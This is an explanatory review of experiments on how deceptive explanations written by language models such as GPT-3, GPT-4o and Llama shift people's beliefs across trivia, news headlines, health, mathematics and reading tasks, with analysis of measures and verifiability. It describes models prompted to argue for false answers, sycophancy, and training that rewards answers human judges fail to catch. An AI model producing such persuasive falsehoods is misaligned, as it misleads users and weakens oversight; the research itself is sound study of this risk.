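# How the effect of deceptive AI explanations varies across subjects and kinds of task

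## What a deceptive explanation is and how its effect is measured

A deceptive AI explanation is a justification that an artificial intelligence (AI) system deliberately produces for a wrong answer or for a wrong verdict on whether a statement is true. Large language models, the text-writing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can argue fluently for false claims, and people who read these arguments sometimes believe them. Researchers have tested this effect with trivia statements, news headlines, health and science claims, logic and mathematics problems, and questions about a text. The effect appears larger for some of these than for others, and the size of the difference depends partly on what the researchers chose to measure.

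### Deception, mistakes and training to convince

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, define a deceptive explanation as one that argues that something true is false or that something false is true. An honest explanation comes from the same system, in the same format, but justifies the correct answer or verdict. A bare label is a verdict given without a reason, such as "this is false".

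A deceptive explanation can consist mostly of true sentences. Danry and colleagues imagine a chatbot defending the headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The chatbot names two processes, freeze-drying and chromatography. A reader can confirm that vaccine makers use both, but the chatbot gives no evidence that they emit significant amounts of greenhouse gases.

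"On purpose" refers to the intentions of the people who set the system up, whether or not the model has any intentions. Danry and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a headline and had it complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because", regardless of the facts. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, a multiple-choice question and an answer, and told it to assume the answer was correct and not to verify it.

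When a system tries to answer correctly, fails, and justifies its wrong answer, the explanation can look identical to a deceptive one. The difference matters when comparing subjects, because an experimenter can instruct a model to deceive on any question, including ones it would never get wrong by itself. Honest mistakes are concentrated in questions that are hard for the model, which may well be hard for people too.

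Training can also produce misleading explanations without anyone asking for them. If developers reward a model whenever a human judge marks its answer as right, the wrong answers that earn a reward are the ones the judge failed to catch, and training strengthens whatever made them hard to catch. Danry and colleagues list a related problem, sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user), among the unintended sources of misleading explanations, because human feedback can favour answers that match a user's beliefs over true ones. The later sections draw on all three kinds of evidence and label each experiment as deliberate deception, honest mistake or training to convince. Only deliberate deception fits the strict definition of a deceptive explanation.

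### One item of each kind

| Task | Item | Deceptive explanation | The facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | The black box in a plane is black. | True: it carries a corrosion-proof matte black paint. | Flight recorders are bright orange. |
| News headline | Planned Parenthood, a US reproductive health organisation, announced "Abort-a-Palooza" on April 2. | True: it is launching a bus tour with stops in several cities, Raleigh among them. | It announced no such event. |
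| Health and science | What keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing? | The epiglottis moves upward and covers the airway like a lid, as a standard physiology textbook describes. | The epiglottis folds down. The right option is that the entrance to the larynx constricts. |
| Logic and mathematics | A price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. Is it back where it started? | Yes: equal percentages up and down cancel out. | 100 becomes 120, and 120 becomes 96. |
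| Reading comprehension | In a ten-page story, why does the captain turn back? | He fears the storm: the explanation quotes a real line about the blackening sky. | Two pages later he admits that a letter from home decided it. |

The trivia and headline items come from *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the 2025 paper. The swallowing question comes from Fan and colleagues. The last two examples are invented.

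The preprint prints the trivia item with its answer key reversed. It gives "true" as the correct verdict, the matte black paint as the honest explanation and the bright orange paint as the deceptive one. If the study used that key, it recorded every participant whom the AI persuaded of the truth as deceived. One such item among 28 trivia statements would not overturn a result, but all the measures below assume that the key is correct.

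A doubtful reader can check the answer to the price question with a pencil, but needs the story to check the answer to the captain question. Verifiability means how easily a particular person, with the time and materials at hand, can find out whether an answer is right. The next section covers the theory of why it should matter. Source access means that the person judging can read the text or data on which the answer depends. Some experiments deliberately withhold it. In a set-up called consultancy, a single adviser is assigned the right or the wrong answer and argues for it to a judge, who may or may not see the source.

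### Four measures

Suppose people rate false statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), receive advice from an AI, and then rate the statements again. The invented averages below cover two subjects. Within each subject, the three groups start with the same average belief, as random assignment would roughly ensure.

| | Before advice | After a wrong bare label | After a deceptive explanation | After an honest explanation |
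|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject A | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Subject B | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The honest-deceptive gap is the difference between people's belief (or accuracy) after deceptive advice and after honest advice on comparable items. In subject A it is 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 points, and in subject B it is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0 points. By this measure, the effect is equally large in both subjects, at half the length of the scale.

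The explanation increment is how much further a deceptive explanation moves people than the same wrong label given without an explanation. In subject A, both move people by 1.0, so the increment is zero and people simply took the AI's word for it. In subject B, the label moves people by 0.5 and the explanation by 1.5, so the increment is 1.0.

The persuasion advantage is how much more people change their rating after a deceptive explanation than after an honest one. It is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 in subject A and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 in subject B. A researcher who had only the gap would therefore report a strong effect in subject A, while one who used the persuasion advantage on the same data would report none, and neither would have made an error. The gap measures how much the result depends on whether the adviser is honest, the increment isolates what the reasons contribute, and the persuasion advantage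 compares how much deceptive and honest explanations change ratings.

Danry and colleagues compute change as the absolute difference between the two ratings of each item. This counts a move away from the explanation's claim the same as a move toward it, and a table of averages doesn't show which occurred. Suppose two people both start at 3 and read that a false statement is true. One moves up to 4, while the other distrusts the argument and moves down to 2. Their average belief has not moved, but their average absolute change is 1.0.

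The fourth measure needs ratings of trust. The trust gap is mean trust in explained wrong answers minus mean trust in explained right answers; above zero, people trust the wrong ones more. Fan and colleagues, who call it the trust miscalibration gap, write it for a question q and a style of explanation s as

ΔT(q, s) = E[T(u, q, deceptive explanation in style s)] − E[T(u, q, honest explanation)],

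where T is the trust that user u reports on a scale from 1 to 7 and E stands for the average over users. A gap of zero means that people do not tell the two apart. It does not mean that they trust either. Ratings of 6 and 6 give zero, and so do ratings of 2 and 2, which is why the gap needs the underlying averages beside it.

Fan and colleagues describe T as willingness to rely on the AI's answer, but their sample survey screen asks people to rate how much they trust "the AI-generated explanation". Someone can find an explanation clear and sensible, give it a 5, and still suspect that the answer is wrong. Participants also rated each item only once, after the advice, so the data can't show whether the advice changed their minds.

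### Why raw figures do not rank

Studies in this field report belief on a scale from 1 to 5, trust on a scale from 1 to 7, accuracy (the share of final answers that are right), or the share of wrong AI answers that people accept. Half a point is 12.5% of the distance from 1 to 5 and 8.3% of the distance from 1 to 7, but these percentages can't be ranked against each other, because belief in a statement and trust in an adviser are different things. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, separates trust, an attitude that people report, from reliance, which an observer can see in what they do. People may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, or have to rely on one that they do not much trust.

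Accuracy is also hard to compare across experiments. Guessing gives an average score of 50% on true/false statements and 25% on questions with four options, so a fall to 50% is a fall to chance in the first format but not in the second. Overall accuracy also depends on how often the AI misleads. Half of the advice was deceptive in the headline and trivia experiment, compared with 30 of 40 items in the study by Fan and colleagues. With the same people and equally persuasive explanations, the larger share of deceptive advice would lower overall accuracy.

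Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Researchers measure it in at least two ways, so figures from different studies may not be comparable. Suppose 100 people answer a yes/no question and an AI argues for the wrong side. Forty people already held the wrong answer and keep it, and 15 of the 60 who started out right switch. If overreliance covers everyone who ends up agreeing with the wrong advice, it is 55%. If it covers only the people who switched, as a share of those who at first disagreed with the AI, it is 15 in 60, or 25%. The review by Raees and Papangelis contains both definitions, one in its text and the other in its formulas. Its comparison of frameworks also includes both. An older view counts the 40 as overreliant, while a 2023 view excludes them because the AI didn't change their answers.

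The measured effect also depends on whether people answer before they see the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, at least some participants answered first, then saw the advice and could revise. This design measures how much people change their answers, but it may also make them less willing to change, because they have already committed themselves. A study that asks only once, after the advice, doesn't have this problem. In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, the second slider started at the participant's first rating, so anyone who left it alone recorded no change.

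### Where people start

The ends of a rating scale limit how much an explanation can change someone's rating. If someone rates a false statement at 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, an honest explanation can lower that rating by at most 0.5, while a deceptive one can raise it by up to 3.5.

Suppose a deceptive and an honest explanation are equally strong, so that each moves the reader halfway to its own end of the scale, 5 for the deceptive one and 1 for the honest one. If the reader starts at 1.5, the deceptive explanation moves them to 3.25, a change of 1.75, and the honest one moves them to 1.25, a change of 0.25. The persuasion advantage is therefore 1.5 points. If the reader starts at 3.0, the same two explanations move them to 4.0 and 2.0, and the persuasion advantage is zero.

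People usually know something about a subject, so their initial ratings tend to fall on the correct side of the midpoint, low for false statements and high for true ones. This leaves deceptive advice more room to move the ratings than honest advice has. A positive persuasion advantage can therefore arise in any subject where people are partly informed, and it can grow as they know more. Danry and colleagues claim in the title of their preprint that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones. That claim rests on this measure, so interpreting it requires taking the starting ratings into account.

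The same applies to accuracy. If people without help answer 90% of questions correctly in an easy subject, deceptive advice can lower their accuracy by up to 90 percentage points. In a hard subject, where they answer 30% correctly, it can lower accuracy by at most 30 points. Comparing the raw drops may then make people seem more vulnerable in the easy subject, even if they resist most of the bad advice there.

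Dividing each change by the room available partly solves this problem, and in the example above it gives 50% for both explanations from either starting point. It works badly near the ends of the scale. From a starting rating of 1.5, an accidental drop of a tenth of a point is 20% of the room available, so small slips with the slider can be mistaken for effects. Choosing items with similar starting ratings is safer. Both approaches require participants to give a rating before they see the advice, or at least a separate group that answers without advice.

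### What a fair comparison would hold constant

The influence of question difficulty can be as large as the effect under study. Fan and colleagues sorted their questions into three levels of difficulty. On the easy ones, mean trust was 3.69 for wrong answers with explanations and 4.98 for right answers with explanations, a trust gap of −1.29. On the hard ones, people trusted the wrong answers more, by 0.20. If a study's medical questions were mostly hard and its history questions mostly easy, deceptive explanations would seem more dangerous in medicine for that reason alone. Fan and colleagues gave each participant a balanced mix of levels and topics, but they based the levels on scores from another language model, GPT-4o, and the questions a model rates as hard may not be the ones people get wrong. The share of people who answer correctly without help would be a better measure of difficulty.

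Explanations should match in length and quality, both across subjects and between the honest and deceptive versions. Danry and colleagues found no significant differences between their honest and deceptive explanations in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. This supports comparing the two versions, but it doesn't show whether GPT-3 wrote equally good arguments about headlines and trivia. Filtering explanations by quality can also bias comparisons between subjects. Fan and colleagues had a model rate how trustworthy each explanation would seem, and removed the lowest-rated ones. If wrong arguments look bad more often in mathematics than in medicine, such a filter removes more of the mathematics arguments, and the remaining ones make people seem easier to deceive about mathematics than they would be with an unfiltered system.

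Whether people find it worthwhile to check an AI's answer depends on their incentives. Raees and Papangelis cite a finding that people rely on AI less when a right answer matters to them, as with an email to a boss, than when little depends on it, as with judging the mood of a tweet. A study participant who is paid by the hour and loses nothing by being wrong is closer to the second situation.

How well people can check an explanation depends on the time and materials they have. In the study by Fan and colleagues, the 40 tasks took 45 minutes on average, including questionnaires, or a little over a minute each. Participants also received a warning whenever they left the page, and nine who left more than five times were excluded. The rule was meant to keep people attentive, but it also discouraged them from looking anything up. That matters little for an arithmetic problem, which a reader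 can work through on the spot, but it makes a question about anatomy much harder to check.

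## Why being able to check an answer should matter

If an AI claims that x = 4 solves the equation x² + x = 12, anyone who can multiply and add can test the claim in seconds. The left side comes to 20, so the answer is wrong, however good the argument for it sounds. Several researchers have built a theory of AI advice on this observation. They argue that a persuasive case for a wrong answer should do little harm where people can easily check the answer. How well this protects people depends on what kind of check is available and whether they use it.

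### Four ways to check

The most reliable way to check an answer is to test it directly, without relying on the explanation. A reader can substitute a solution back into its equation, run a program on inputs with known results, or work out what happens to a price of 100 after a 20% rise and a 20% fall. Even this kind of check can miss an error. Substituting 3 into x² = 9 confirms that 3 is a solution but doesn't reveal that −3 is another, so the false claim that 3 is the only solution would pass.

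Checking an answer against a source means comparing it with text or data that shows whether it is correct. The reader has to find the right passage and understand it. In the invented story about the captain, the deceptive explanation quotes a real line about the sky, and a reader who looks up only that line will think it confirms the answer.

Checking an answer from memory takes almost no effort and is often the only check a headline reader can make, but it is only as reliable as the memory. For example, someone who vaguely recalls a flap that closes over the windpipe would find that the false account of swallowing matches what they know.

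A reader can also check only the reasoning, by testing whether each step follows from the one before. This can expose a contradiction or a calculation error, but not a false premise that is consistent with the rest of the argument. In June 2024, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One question was how many grains of rice lie on the last square of a Go board if the first square holds one grain and the number doubles from square to square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong size of board. A participant accepted its answer at first and noticed the error only after looking at sources. Redoing the doubling would not have revealed the error, because even a mathematics problem can depend on a fact that calculation can't check.

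### Checkable in principle and checked in practice

A proof that takes a mathematician an hour to verify is checkable in principle, but a novice with one minute cannot check it and can only decide whether to trust it.

Psychologists who study group problem-solving have an idea close to verifiability, called demonstrability. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) applies it to AI advice. A group member who has the right answer can win the others over if four conditions hold: the group shares a language or a mathematical system; it has enough information to solve the problem; the members who can't solve it know enough to recognise a correct solution; and the member who has the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. The fourth condition isn't met when a person is alone with a deceptive AI, because nobody is presenting the right answer. The person has to notice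 that something is wrong and then find the truth unaided.

A simple model separates the willingness to check from the power of the check:

chance of staying misled = 1 − (c × e)

Here c is the chance that a person convinced by the explanation then checks the answer, and e is the chance that checking exposes the error. In an invented example, half of these people check in both subjects, and checking exposes the error 90% of the time for an arithmetic problem and 20% of the time for a health claim. The share who stay misled is then 1 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 55% for the arithmetic problem and 1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 90% for the health claim. The table adds two other rates of checking.

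| Chance of checking (c) | Still misled: arithmetic problem (e = 0.9) | Still misled: health claim (e = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 82% |

The two subjects differ by 7 percentage points when only one person in ten checks, and by 63 points when nine in ten do. An experiment on hurried, indifferent participants could therefore find almost no difference between subjects even if one is far easier to check. More checking also helps less with the health claim, which would still mislead 80% of people if everyone checked it.

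The model leaves out people who never believed the explanation, and it assumes that whoever finds the error rejects the answer. It also treats c and e as separate, although people are probably more likely to check an answer when the check is quick and decisive.

### What makes people check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by being right, and accept the answer when checking isn't worth the effort. In five experiments, 731 participants saw mazes with four possible exits and had to say which one could be reached. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted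 on the maze, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In 50 by 50 mazes, it reduced this overreliance by an estimated 1.74, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably holds the true value) from 0.89 to 2.76. These figures are in the statistical model's units, not percentage points, so they show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. Vasconcelos and colleagues reason that a small maze is about as easy to solve as a route is to trace, so the route saves no work. In a large maze, tracing the route takes much less work than searching for the exit.

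They then made the explanation harder to use by giving the route as a list of words ("left, up, right"), which participants had to trace on the maze themselves. These participants accepted more wrong exits than people with the highlighted route, and about as many as people with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the researchers instead made the explanation easier to use by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

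In an experiment with 114 people and large mazes, participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, 76 people chose repeatedly between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and a maze with an explanation as well, for less pay. They gave up about 17 credits more for the explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one. These results support the idea that people decide whether to check partly by weighing the effort against the reward. In the model, the bonus raised c, and the blue line made the error so obvious that e was close to 1.

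The mazes are an unusually favourable case for checking, however, because only one exit can be reached and any route to a wrong exit must cross a wall. A deceptive argument in prose need not contain such a flaw, as the headline about vaccine production showed.

### When an explanation helps the check

Fok argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that whether it faithfully describes the AI's reasoning matters much less. Fok compares the cases where explanations help to a class of computing problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each link once.

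Small changes to a task can remove this advantage. If the question were which of three exits is closest, a valid route to one exit would settle little, because the reader would need the shortest route to all three. The task also matters when the explanation is a genuine quotation highlighted in a text. A sentence from a trusted encyclopedia saying that Einstein was born in Ulm settles where he was born, but praise from a film review does not settle whether the review is favourable, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

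As evidence, Fok lists 29 results from earlier experiments and marks whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. People working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone in all five cases where it did, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, they also did better when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, and their categories don't follow subject lines. They count logic questions with written rationales as unverifiable and trivia questions from Quizbowl, a quiz competition, as verifiable. Anyone who assumed that logic is checkable and trivia is not would have predicted the reverse. This supports the view that verifiability depends on what the person has in front of them, but it also shows how easily the label can be fitted to a result. Also, when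 a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, that is a different achievement from a person resisting an argument designed to mislead.

### From mazes to words

Four of Fok's five favourable cases involve verbal questions, so the theory is not confined to grid puzzles. However, the text studies most similar to the maze experiment gave no support to its result. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran these two studies before turning to mazes. They used questions about Wikipedia passages, one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard one, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the passage. They saw no sign of a large effect, stopped both studies well short of the planned number of participants, and published no values.

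The researchers' explanation is that five paragraphs weren't hard enough. At least 7 of 17 participants in one study and 17 of 57 in the other, all in the hard version without highlights, wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. The explanation may be correct, but the researchers offered it after seeing the results. The written routes are another reason for caution because deceptive AI explanations are usually prose too, although a list of turns is not much like an argument.

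The main experiment by Kim and colleagues, in August 2024, is a better guide to verbal tasks. Each of the 308 participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. For the wrong answers, the researchers asked it to explain why the incorrect answer was correct, so these explanations were deliberately deceptive. The researchers let participants open any links provided but told them not to search the web themselves.

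| What came with the wrong answer | Participants who gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% |
| Three sources | 68.2% |
| Explanation and three sources | 76.9% |

Without sources, adding an explanation made people 4.6 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's wrong answer. The increase had little room to be larger, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, and most people accepted the wrong answer even without an explanation. Still, the effect was the opposite of the one in the large mazes, where an explanation exposed the AI's errors.

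Without an explanation, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. Adding an explanation undid most of that benefit, possibly because it made checking seem unnecessary. When a wrong answer came with sources, participants opened at least one in 27.9% of cases without an explanation and 22.1% with one, though this effect was not statistically significant across right and wrong answers together. The evidence is clearer for wrong answers without sources, where participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time when they saw only the answer and 27.6% when they also saw an explanation.

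The clicks give a rough estimate of the model's two quantities, c and e. Participants opened a source in 154 of the 616 cases in which a wrong answer came with sources, so c was 0.25. They answered correctly 37.0% of the time after opening a source and 24.2% of the time when they opened nothing. If the two groups were otherwise alike, 75.8% of those who clicked would have been wrong without clicking, but only 63.0% were wrong. Clicking would then have corrected about 17% of those who would otherwise have been wrong, making e about 0.17. With these values, about 96% of the people who would be misled without clicking stay misled.

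The two groups probably differed, since people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or already suspicious. The estimate also leaves out any effect of merely seeing a link. Still, the figure is sobering, because a good reference work could settle these questions and the sources were real and mostly accurate. Checking also varied greatly with the setting. The overall click rate was 25.8%, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, whereas the rate was 63.8% in the earlier sessions where a researcher was watching.

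Three of the 12 false explanations contradicted themselves, so readers could reject them without consulting a source. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory explanations, even though everything they needed to reject them was on the screen, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones. Contradictions seem to help people reject false explanations, but with only three such questions, the difference may have other causes. Models newer than GPT-4o probably contradict themselves less often.

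### When people verify

Few studies measure checking directly. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on how people handle chatbot errors. They divide the process into finer steps than the model above: a person has to suspect the answer, try to check it, succeed, and let the result change the decision. All 18 studies in their summary table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine suspicion. In the other studies, when people accept a wrong answer, it is usually impossible to tell whether they never doubted it or doubted it but failed to find the error.

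The review also finds that no study compared how closely people scrutinise different kinds of content. People may take more care over a health claim than over trivia because more depends on it, which would raise c in a subject where e is low. A general warning that the AI can make mistakes seems to have little effect. Blanchard and colleagues find it more promising to tell people where a particular system tends to fail, though there is still little evidence for this.

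### Predictions for the five kinds of task

To test the theory, researchers need to measure separately how easily people can check an answer. Otherwise, if people fall for a false mathematical argument, a defender can always reply that the problem was too hard for them to check, and no result could count against the theory. Researchers can tell another group that the answer may be wrong, give it the same time and materials, and record how often its members find the error. They also need evidence that participants in the main experiment checked the answer at all, because the theory predicts little difference between subject areas when they don't.

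The predictions below assume that people without help find the questions equally hard, and that the explanations are equally well written. "Lookup" means being allowed to consult outside sources.

| Task | Check available to a typical participant | Prediction | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Memory, or a quick lookup if allowed | Many stay misled without lookup, far fewer with it | Lookup makes little difference even to those who use it |
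| News headlines | Memory and a sense of what is plausible | About as many stay misled as with trivia when there is no lookup | A clear difference from trivia remains when starting beliefs match |
| Health and science claims | Memory, or technical sources that take time to understand | Many stay misled, and lookup helps less than it does with trivia | Lay readers reject false claims as often as they reject wrong answers to short arithmetic problems |
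| Logic and mathematics | Recalculating, or testing the answer | The fewest stay misled, though more do as the check gets longer | People stay misled about short problems as often as about trivia |
| Reading comprehension | The text, if they have it | Few stay misled with a short text, many without it | Having the text makes little difference |

The experiment by Kim and colleagues already casts some doubt on the prediction for trivia, because people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time.

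## Trivia statements and news headlines in one experiment

According to the theory, deceptive explanations should work about equally well on trivia statements and news headlines when people can't look anything up. Danry and colleagues ran an experiment on both, using the same procedure and the same model, GPT-3. They discuss the trivia results only in an appendix to the 2024 preprint. The text of the 2025 paper covers only the headline results, but its supplementary tables include both, and most of the comparison below comes from them.

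### A pilot with 14 headlines

*Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot in which 128 people judged 14 true and false headlines before and after reading an explanation by GPT-3. The researchers' score, weighted accuracy, seems to give partial credit for leaning toward the correct answer.

| Weighted accuracy | Before the explanation | After an honest explanation | After a deceptive explanation |
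|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |

Averaged over true and false headlines, honest explanations raised accuracy by 23.7 points and deceptive ones lowered it by 24.2, which fits the paper's title. In this small set, however, the size of the effect depended more on whether an explanation called the headline true or false than on whether it was honest. Explanations that called a headline true shifted accuracy by 31 points when honest and 37 when deceptive, while those that called a headline false shifted it by 17 and 11 points.

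The pilot attributed half the explanations to a human fact-checker and half to an AI system, though GPT-3 wrote them all. The stated source made no significant difference to accuracy (56.1% and 57.6%) or to trust. The pilot didn't include labels without explanations, so it can't show whether people responded to GPT-3's reasons or only to its verdicts.

### The main experiment

The main experiment added trivia statements and labels without explanations. The researchers randomly assigned participants in the United States to judge either headlines or trivia, with advice given either as labels alone or with explanations. Of the 589 people who judged headlines, 289 saw only labels and 300 saw explanations. Of the 610 who judged trivia, 299 saw only labels and 311 saw explanations. Everyone rated 20 statements from 1 to 5, before and after seeing the advice.

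The headlines were mostly about American politics, and many date from the spring of 2022. A true one reported that President Biden had visited US troops in Poland, and a false one that Dick Cheney, a former vice-president, had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay. The trivia came from a true-or-false quiz on the British website of the magazine *Cosmopolitan* and included statements about the number of lifts in the Empire State Building and the points for a K in Scrabble.

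The researchers also showed GPT-3 different sample explanations for the two subjects. They took 12 from articles by professional fact-checkers for headlines and 12 from online quiz material for trivia. Random assignment makes the two groups of people comparable, but not the statements or the explanations.

### What people believed after the advice

Danry and colleagues publish a regression model of how much people believed a statement after receiving the advice. Adding its coefficients gives the average rating for each combination of statement and advice. For a false headline with a deceptive explanation, for example, the average is 1.68 − 0.07 + 0.71 + 0.32 = 2.64.

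| Average belief (1 to 5) | Correct label | Wrong label | Honest explanation | Deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 1.68 | 2.39 | 1.61 | 2.64 |
| True headlines | 3.62 | 2.61 | 3.77 | 2.36 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 3.48 | 2.27 | 3.47 |
| True trivia | 3.81 | 2.43 | 3.90 | 2.25 |

People believed false headlines 1.03 points more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, and false trivia statements 1.20 points more. They believed true headlines 1.41 points less after deceptive explanations, and true trivia statements 1.65 points less. By this measure, GPT-3 influenced people's beliefs about trivia more than their beliefs about headlines.

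After honest explanations, people could tell true from false, on average rating true headlines 2.16 points higher than false ones and true trivia statements 1.63 points higher than false ones. After wrong labels, they still rated true headlines 0.22 points higher than false ones, but they rated true trivia 1.05 points lower than false trivia. After deceptive explanations, they rated true items lower than false ones for both headlines (by 0.28 points) and trivia (by 1.22 points).

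Even so, deceived participants' mean rating for false headlines, 2.64, was on the "false" side of the midpoint, whereas their mean rating for false trivia, 3.47, was on the "true" side.

### What the reasons added

The next table shows the influence of the AI's verdict separately from that of its reasons. Each figure is the size of the shift in belief toward the AI's claim, so a positive number means more belief in a false statement or less belief in a true one.

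| | Gap with labels | Gap with explanations | Growth in the gap | Deceptive explanation compared with wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 0.71 | 1.03 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| True headlines | 1.01 | 1.41 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| False trivia | 1.19 | 1.20 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| True trivia | 1.38 | 1.65 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The last column is the explanation increment in the strict sense. The column before it shows the growth in the gap, on which Danry and colleagues base their conclusion about explanations. For headlines, this growth is larger than the strict increment because honest explanations also worked slightly better than correct labels. By either measure, explanations added something for headlines and almost nothing for false trivia. They added somewhat more for true trivia, but neither of the two trivia terms that test for an effect of explanations is statistically significant.

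Danry and colleagues report that wrong labels decreased belief in true headlines (coefficient −1.72) and that deceptive explanations decreased it further (−0.72). Both coefficients are interaction terms, so they measure how much the effect on true headlines differs from the effect on false ones. The effect on true headlines is the sum of the interaction term and the effect on false headlines. This gives 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01 for the label and 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.40 for the extra effect of the explanation. A wrong label therefore lowered belief in true headlines by a quarter of the scale, not by almost half, as −1.72 would imply if read alone.

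The contrast between headlines and trivia is also less certain than the significance results suggest, because an effect that is significant for headlines but not for trivia may still be about the same size in both. The researchers do not report a direct test of the difference, but their standard errors (the typical size of chance error in an estimate) allow a rough one, because different people judged different statements in the two subjects. For false statements, the gap grew by 0.31 points more for headlines than for trivia, with a standard error of about 0.19 for that difference. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, and this one is 1.6 times. Combining true and false statements gives a similar ratio, 1.5.

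The evidence that bare labels have a larger effect on trivia is much stronger. For false statements, the gap with labels is 0.48 points larger for trivia, more than three times the standard error of about 0.14. Averaged over true and false statements, the gap with labels is 0.86 for headlines and 1.29 for trivia. With explanations, the gaps are 1.22 and 1.43, so explanations removed about half of the difference between headlines and trivia. The experiment gives good evidence that people accept an AI's unexplained verdict more readily about trivia than about news, and weaker evidence that explanations matter more for news.

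The trivia result agrees with the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations by a much newer model also did little to make wrong answers more persuasive. In both experiments, the answer alone had already persuaded many people, which left fewer for an explanation to persuade.

### Were deceptive explanations more persuasive than honest ones?

The claim that deceptive explanations are more persuasive is based on the persuasion advantage, which the researchers had not planned to test. In the text, they report an advantage of 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. But the supplementary table with the same two numbers labels its columns "News Headlines" and "Trivia Items", which would make 0.40 the figure for trivia.

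The numbers of ratings show that the text is right. The two columns cover 2,336 and 3,664 ratings, a total of 6,000, which is what 300 people judging 20 headlines each would produce. The 311 people who saw trivia explanations produced 6,220 ratings. The split between the columns also matches the headlines, since 11 of the 28 (39%) were false and 2,336 is 39% of 6,000. Another supplementary table has a similar problem. Its "Trivia Items" column implies an average belief of 0.35 in false statements after honest explanations, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1.

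Neither the paper nor the preprint gives a persuasion advantage for trivia. It should be possible to calculate one from the study's public repository, *AI systems that generate deceptive explanations can amplify beliefs in false information* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues), which lists files of raw and processed ratings for both trivia and news headlines. Danry and colleagues archived a copy of the repository in July 2023.

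For headlines, the average starting ratings can be estimated from the published tables. On false headlines, honest explanations changed ratings by 0.39 points on average and left them at 1.61, so the starting average was at most 2.00. Deceptive explanations changed ratings by 0.68 and left them at 2.64, so the starting average was at least 1.96. If both sets of ratings had the same starting average, it was between 1.96 and 2.00. The same reasoning puts the starting average for true headlines between 3.23 and 3.30.

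These narrow ranges also show which way people moved, which the absolute changes alone can't show. Allowing for rounding and chance, nearly all the movement must have been toward what the AI claimed. If many people had moved away from it, the averages would have stayed too close to the starting point to fit these ranges.

The starting averages also show how much room each explanation had:

| | Honest explanation | Deceptive explanation |
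|---|---|---|
| False headlines, starting near 2.0 | 0.39 of 1.0 points available (39%) | 0.68 of 3.0 points available (23%) |
| True headlines, starting near 3.3 | 0.54 of 1.7 points available (32%) | 0.94 of 2.3 points available (41%) |

Relative to how far the ratings could move, deceptive explanations still had a larger effect than honest ones on true headlines, but a smaller effect on false headlines. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations, like fake news, may persuade through novelty and emotion, but the starting ratings are enough to account for their advantage on false headlines. The claim that deception is more persuasive than honesty therefore holds up better for casting doubt on true news than for promoting false news.

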